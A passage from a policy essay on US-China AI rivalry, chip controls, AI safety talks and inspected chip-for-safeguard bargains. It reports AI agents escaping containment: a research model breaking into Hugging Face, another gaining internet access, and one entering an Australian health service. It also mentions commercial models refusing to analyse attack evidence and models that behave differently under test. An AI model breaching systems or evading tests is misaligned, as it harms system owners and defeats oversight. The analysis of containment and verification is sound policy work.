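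OpenAI took the most expensive steps. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with reduced safeguards. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some training, according to Axios. After another research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

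The two pauses lasted under four weeks in total, so OpenAI gave up little of the American lead over China. It had much less time to spare in its competition with Anthropic, which makes the decision to pause more impressive. But OpenAI paused because its containment had failed, and a more careful company would have found the weaknesses before an agent did.

### Do the decisions follow the retaliation?

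If retaliation reduced caution, the looser safety decisions should cluster around the escalations. The table lists the main safety decisions, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes to their own frameworks, alongside events in the dispute at the time.

| Date | Chips and minerals | Safety decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China requires gallium and germanium licences | China drops blanket licensing from its AI rules | Looser |
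| October 2023 | Tighter chip limits, then graphite licences | Biden signs an executive order on AI safety | Stricter |
| January 2025 | United States announces worldwide chip limits (AI Diffusion Rule) | Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser |
| April–June 2025 | Tariff war and magnet shortage | OpenAI lets itself relax safeguards if a rival does; House votes to ban state AI laws | Looser |
| July 2025 | Calm after the London deal | AI Action Plan | Looser |
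| September 2025 | Affiliates rule | California enacts SB 53 | Stricter |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Truce | Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws; Anthropic weakens its pause pledge | Looser |
| June 2026 | Blacklists on both sides | Voluntary review of new models | Stricter |
| August 2026 | Chinese limits on drone parts | OpenAI's first pause | Stricter |
| September 2026 | Truce extended | Trump rejects a slowdown; OpenAI's second pause | Mixed |
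| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Z.ai and Concordia publish their framework | Stricter |

The safety decision was stricter in five of the eight rows with a new escalation and looser in all three rows without one. This does not fit the suspected chain from retaliation to less caution. For example, SB 53 became law on the day the affiliates rule came out. Trump dismissed the slowdown about a week before he welcomed Xi to Washington and extended the truce.

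I don't think escalation makes anyone more careful. The stricter decisions had obvious local causes, such as California's legislative calendar and OpenAI's security failures. Eleven rows is a small sample, and a different choice of decisions could change the count. Most of these decisions took months to prepare, so their timing is only a rough guide to their causes. For example, the spring escalation of 2025 could have hardened the July Action Plan, but Trump had ordered the plan in January, before imposing any new tariffs on China.

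A slow effect also wouldn't show up in the timeline. Fear of China might build up over years and make every safety rule a little harder to pass, whatever happened that month. Abiri dates the spread of the race argument to around 2022, the year of the first broad chip controls. But ChatGPT came out seven weeks after those controls and would have started a contest over AI even without them, so the date doesn't show that the controls spread the argument.

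The American officials who opposed a slowdown talked about how good Chinese AI was and how small the American lead might become. They didn't mention gallium or magnets. China's retaliation therefore seems to have contributed little to the American case against regulation, and Chinese models seem to have contributed much more.

### Competition among companies

The July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic once promised to pause whatever others did, but now promises to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. Reviewers saw the same idea across the industry, that a developer need not apply its rules strictly when its competitors don't.

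These clauses generally refer to competing developers in any country, and the closest competitors of American companies are other American companies. Amodei blamed commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom. His admission is more credible because he runs one of the companies involved and might be expected to blame foreign competitors instead. Commercial competition also explains why pledges weakened during the truce, and why Mistral and xAI did so badly.

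But China does matter to what the companies say they would accept. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither offered to stop first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta went further in August 2026, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, stressing the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing in nearly the same words.

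The two explanations fit together because, in the race model, the rival that limits the leader's caution can change. While the American companies compete freely, that rival is another American company, but if they agreed to slow down together, it would be a Chinese laboratory. The American companies have come closest to such an agreement in September 2026. The China argument did the most damage then, because the government, which could have made the slowdown binding, used that argument to refuse. Sacks replied that the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. Each of them could, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

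The chip controls may also have made Amodei's proposed slowdown harder for Chinese readers to trust, even without any retaliation. Experts quoted by Qi in the state newspaper Global Times said that Amodei and his critics shared the aim of containing China. State media would probably have been suspicious of any American proposal. But Amodei is also the best-known advocate of denying China chips, so a Chinese reader had some reason to suspect that his slowdown was meant to preserve the American lead.

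### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to win the race fails even as a security policy. He thinks it can only work if three things are true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Being first brings more security than careless deployment destroys.

He disputes the first by pointing out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on a standard knowledge test fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. He disputes the second by saying that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors and developers. As for the third, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier in the near future, and later to push countries into deploying systems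 they can't control. He uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" for the result, in which each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them less safe.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead has weakened. Scores on an easy test bunch together near the top even when one side is ahead. Measured in months, the gap between American and Chinese models hasn't closed since early 2025, and the American advantage in compute is larger than the tenfold figure he used. Even a temporary lead of six to nine months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Someone who expects that will value each month of lead far more than Abiri does.

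His argument is strongest on the second premise, though Astral Codex Ten has better numbers for it than he does. People at AI companies told the blog that the testing and disclosure in laws like SB 53 might add about 1% to the cost of training, including staff time and delays. Stricter proposals, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China, these added costs would mean it could train a model about 9.8 times as large instead of ten times. The essay cites an estimate that selling China the best available chips would cut the advantage to about two times. Officials who reject the safety rules because they slow the United States, but accept the chip sales, can't be judging both by their effect on the race.

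This doesn't hold for every rule. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination and to offer appeals. That could slow adoption, where China hopes to win. A long pause by the United States alone would set it back much more than either kind of rule, since a seven-month halt would use up its whole lead.

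The best reply to Abiri uses his own point about rapid diffusion. If dangerous abilities spread within months, a rule that binds only American developers won't keep them from a terrorist who can download a Chinese model. It might even make defence harder. Commey describes how Hugging Face, after the July break-in, asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack. They refused because the evidence contained real hacking commands, so its team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that it ran on its own computers.

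Rules in one country are a weak defence against misuse once a comparable open model exists elsewhere. They can still delay misuse, and a few months may be enough to repair the most serious software flaws. They can do more against accidents. The agent that broke into Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, and a rule that made the company contain it would have worked whatever Chinese developers did.

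## AI safety talks and proposals to trade chips for safeguards

An agent that escaped from an American laboratory could enter a Chinese ministry's network as easily as it entered Hugging Face's. Officials in Beijing would then have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Partly because of risks like this, the two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024. The talks have continued through several rounds of chip controls but have produced few commitments. Researchers have proposed larger bargains in which China would accept safeguards in return for chips or knowledge. These would require the two governments to negotiate over chips and AI safety together, which American officials have so far refused to do.

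### Five meetings, two accounts of each

In November 2023, a month after the United States had tightened its chip export limits, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

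The US and Chinese accounts matched most closely after Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise demanded little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine and neither can inspect the other's command systems.

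The United States and China revived the goal of AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Two months later the governments had announced few details.

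| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol against misuse by non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for SI incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents |
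| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's September text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Officials probably mean the same systems, but the difference could matter if someone later has to decide whether an accident with an ordinary chatbot counts as an "SI incident".

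The governments disagree more seriously about where the talks should lead. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day that article appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The two sides were still split in Shenzhen, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

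The accounts differ most on Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI must not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement and attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone, as something the two countries should work towards. Perhaps Xi agreed in conversation and his officials chose not to publish it, or perhaps Bessent mistook a general remark for a specific promise. At least once before, after the Geneva trade talks of 2025, American officials had read more into a Chinese commitment than China accepted.

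Even a published promise to involve humans would not settle how much control they have. A commander who approves a hundred targets in a minute because a machine recommended them is involved in the decisions but has little control over them.

### What is operating

The dialogue has had one confirmed meeting. On 20 September, Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. EconoTimes reported on 17 November, in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), that the governments had set no separate date for the next exchange. By early December there was no public sign that the next exchange had taken place, unless the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counted.

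The two governments seem only to have agreed to create the incident channel. A week after the White House announced it, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described it as a system Washington intended to propose. On 10 November Bessent spoke of it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government has said who would answer the messages or what would count as an incident.

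The second omission is harder to fix. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. It found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, whether Washington had to report the incident would have depended on the reporting threshold. A low threshold would oblige American officials to tell Beijing about embarrassing but harmless failures, and probably about some unreleased models. A high threshold would leave Beijing to discover smaller intrusions itself, and those are the easiest to mistake for spying.

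Warnings also help only if the other side believes them. The channel is for what the tit-for-tat games treat as errors in the act, when a state does something its leaders did not intend. But a state caught deliberately hacking its rival would also call it an accident. To be believed, the sender would have to include information a spy would want to hide, such as the addresses the agent used, its logs, or a way to shut it down. That information would reveal something about the laboratory, so a government would send it only if it feared retaliation more than disclosure.

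Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. In both cases the Chinese side chose not to answer, probably because nobody had yet decided what to say. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help establish facts early. An official with a standing instruction to answer wouldn't have to wait for the leadership to settle its position.

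### Did chip controls ever stop the talks?

Disputes over chips and AI do not seem to have stopped the United States and China from holding talks. The Geneva meeting fell on the day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips, and a week after the United States revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply Huawei. The Lima statement came about two weeks before the December 2024 controls. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, and said Beijing was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless and attended the talks twelve days later. The presidents met in Shenzhen three days after Washington restricted remote access to chips.

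Other disputes have also stopped talks between the United States and China. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military ones. In June 2023 its defence minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet his American counterpart while he was under American sanctions. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control consultations over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Li's refusal comes closest to a case of trade restrictions stopping talks, but the sanctions were on him personally, so meeting under them would have been humiliating.

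Chinese officials seem to treat chip controls as a grievance to raise in safety talks, as they did in Geneva, but not as a reason to walk out. This may not have been tested yet, because the talks have required so little of either side that suspending them would give up little and punish nobody. The controls may also have done some damage that the record doesn't show. After Geneva the two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years, and they never explained why. The American election and the change of administration can explain much of the gap, but not obviously all of it.

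Chip controls and AI safety are also less separate than American officials imply. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said after the September meeting that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks. But *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The same people handle tariffs, magnets and AI risk at the same meetings. If the truce lapses on 10 January and the trade teams stop meeting, the AI dialogue will probably stop too, even if nobody intends it.

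The arrangement has some merit because the trade teams had held eight rounds of talks by September 2026 and can reach their presidents, whereas the diplomats who discussed AI in Geneva never met again. A better design might use the trade teams to get agreement on the channel and then hand it to officials who would keep it running during a trade war. The channel could also operate under the memorandum on crisis communication that China and the United States have said their militaries will conclude as soon as possible.

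The two governments also want different things from the talks. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. He had every reason to say that, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos model had just shown that AI could find and exploit software flaws on a new scale. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control attaché in Beijing, thinks talking gives Washington a view of China's successes and failures in AI, and of vulnerabilities the United States might exploit (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a fair argument for an American audience, but it gives any Chinese official who reads it a reason to keep quiet.

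Keeping chips off the agenda has protected the talks, but it has also ruled out the bargains that might change how either country builds AI. Washington is willing in principle to trade chip access, since it used H20 licences to obtain magnets in 2025, but it hasn't asked for safety measures in return.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

An early model for such a trade is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and received help with civilian nuclear power. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, applies the idea to technology races. The leader shares knowledge, and in return the laggard gives up a dangerous line of development.

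A calculation with made-up numbers shows when both sides would agree. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either side and each would lose 100 in a disaster. If the laggard races, the chance of disaster rises by five percentage points, an average loss of 5 for each side.

| Laggard's chance of winning if it races | What the laggard loses by giving up | What the leader gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
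| 45% | 45 − 5 = 40 | 45 + 5 = 50 |

In the first row, the laggard will accept any package of knowledge worth more than 5 to it, and the leader will offer any package that reduces its own payoff by less than 15. In the second row the range is just as wide, but the leader must give up far more. The shared danger makes a deal possible, because without it the laggard would lose exactly what the leader gained. The laggard's chance of winning determines how much the leader must give up. On this reasoning, chip controls could reduce the concessions needed for an agreement by lowering China's chances, provided that they don't also persuade Beijing that an American victory would be intolerable.

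The deal is easier to reach than to keep. The leader can't take back knowledge it has shared, and that knowledge may help the laggard race. If it doubled the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, breaking the pact would be worth 15 to the laggard, so the deliveries still to come would have to be worth more than that. The leader should therefore share in instalments. The laggard, in turn, worries that the leader will stop delivering once the dangerous programme is gone.

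Both fears came true in North Korea. In 1994 it froze its plutonium reactors under inspection, and the United States and its partners promised it two civilian power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The oil often came late, and builders didn't pour concrete for the first reactor until 2002. That autumn Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the freeze had kept the plutonium reactors shut for eight years, which is a long time in AI development.

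The most damaging objection to an AI version of the nuclear bargain is that dangerous AI work is hard to separate from useful work. A power station and a bomb programme need different equipment, but the model that writes a company's software can also attack its network. A lagging country that gave up the dangerous work might have to give up its best general models, and no plausible offer of knowledge would make up for that. China would also notice that the nuclear treaty let the states that already had nuclear weapons keep them.

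A more limited arrangement, in which the two sides share only knowledge that makes AI safer and neither gives anything up, is more realistic. At a Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to contain AI agents and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Laboratories in both countries have these problems. Kyle Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing" about incidents, using information that is already public at first. Neither side has much reason to break such an arrangement, but it would do little to slow a developer that was deliberately cutting corners.

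### Chips in return for inspected safeguards

Chips are a better thing to trade than knowledge in one respect, because inspectors can count them. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition, led by the United States and its allies, whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and deny chips to states that undercut the rules. A proposal called the Secure Chips Agreement likewise offers access to advanced chips in exchange for inspected safeguards. In a trade with China the steps might run as follows:

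1. China declares the data centres that will receive the chips.
2. American suppliers deliver a first batch.
3. Inspectors check that the laboratories using them follow agreed rules on testing and containment.
4. If the checks go well, the next batch follows, and if they don't, deliveries stop.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can show whether such a trade makes AI safer. Inspected safeguards set a minimum level for the second team's precautions. The leader can then choose a safety level equal to that minimum plus its lead without risk of being overtaken. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 gave a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the chips halve the lead to 0.1. With a minimum of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, which is safer than before, but with a minimum of 0.3 it can choose only 0.4, which is less safe. So the safeguards have to be demanding, and the chips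 have to depend on them. Selling H200s without safety conditions, as Washington now does, shrinks the lead and sets no minimum. American laboratories would need a similar minimum too, or competition among them would still hold down the leader's safety level.

China would keep its side of the deal if it expected future chips to be worth more than the freedom it gave up. The United States would do the same if it could see how the chips were being used and valued the safeguards more than its lost lead.

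Chatham House, a London think tank, has argued that chip controls make a poor bargaining tool, and weak Chinese demand for the H200 has so far supported this view. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips. Beijing is unlikely to accept inspectors in exchange for chips it is discouraging its companies from buying. American promises are also less credible after Washington twice restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with its rules. If a deal failed, China would keep the chips it had already received, and the United States would have given up part of its lead without getting lasting safeguards in return.

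These objections are much weaker for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The companies clearly want this access, since some of the best Chinese laboratories depend on it. Data centre owners can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses and can cut off access the same day. The November rule already makes Chinese customers' access depend on case-by-case licences, so the Commerce Department could, without a new treaty, offer approval to laboratories that publish a safety framework and let outsiders test their models before release.

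China would have to accept that its best laboratories trained AI on machines Washington could switch off, and that American officials might learn a lot about their work. Individual companies might agree to those terms without their government's formal involvement, though Beijing could forbid it. A bigger risk is that Washington would revoke the licences in an unrelated dispute, such as one over drones or soybeans, and no Chinese laboratory would then adopt safeguards in exchange for chips again.

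### Checks built into the chips

Inspectors can't watch every data centre, so some researchers want the chips themselves to help with verification. The simplest method checks a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a signed challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that fast can't be in Shenzhen. The method would help against smuggling but can't show what the chip is computing.

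Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) went further, proposing that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could collect a small sample of chips and check that their snapshots fit the record. If a developer used 10,000 chips out of a million for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

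That calculation depends on a complete list of chips, but China's list would probably leave out smuggled ones, which a laboratory that wanted to cheat would use. Such a laboratory might also use Huawei's chips, which would have the checks only if China agreed to build them in.

Both sides would also have to trust the device. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns about location tracking and remote shutdown, features that American legislators had been discussing. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. Unless Chinese engineers could inspect the design, Chinese officials would find it very hard to tell a chip that reports accurately on safety from one that is also used for spying. Americans would have to worry that China had tampered with the chips, since it could open any it owned. The checks would probably work only with sealed cases and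 visits by inspectors.

American laboratories would presumably have to accept the same devices and Chinese inspectors, and Washington has given no sign that it would consider this. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the US government, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control suited AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He suggested shared standards and principles instead.

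### How long an agreement could last

Even a well-inspected agreement would weaken over time, because a cheater could do more each year with the chips it hid. If an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, its safety margin is the compute a dangerous run needs divided by the compute a cheater could hide for as long as the run takes. Forecasters expect China's total compute to nearly double in 2027, and a cheater that hides a fixed share of it could then hide nearly twice as much. Better methods also shrink the margin by reducing the compute a dangerous run needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year.

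Together, the two trends would shrink the margin about sixfold a year. If the agreement also stopped the growth in chips, only the better methods would shrink the margin, by about threefold a year.

| Margin when the agreement begins | Years until a cheater can match it, if chips keep growing | Years, if the number of chips is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

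While the number of chips keeps growing, finding ten times as many hidden chips therefore extends an agreement by only about 15 months. If a cheater could hide 1% of China's compute, or about 46,000 H100-equivalents, and a dangerous run needed ten times that, the agreement would last a little over a year. If the cheater could use all of the smuggled chips, perhaps a million H100-equivalents, it would have more than enough for a dangerous run on the first day. Any serious agreement would have to begin by finding the smuggled chips.

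These figures are rough. Algorithms might improve more slowly if nobody could test them in large runs, or faster now that AI does much of the research. A cheater would also have to keep thousands of engineers quiet, which the figures don't account for.

A short agreement could still be worth having if both sides used the time to learn how to contain their models. It would be hard to keep near its end, because each side would expect the other to be preparing to race and would have a reason to start first. The governments could renew it regularly and lower the permitted size of a training run as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, the limit after three years would be a twenty-seventh of the original. Inspectors would then be visiting ordinary companies as well as the few laboratories that caused the original concern, and the treaty would regulate a large part of both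 economies.
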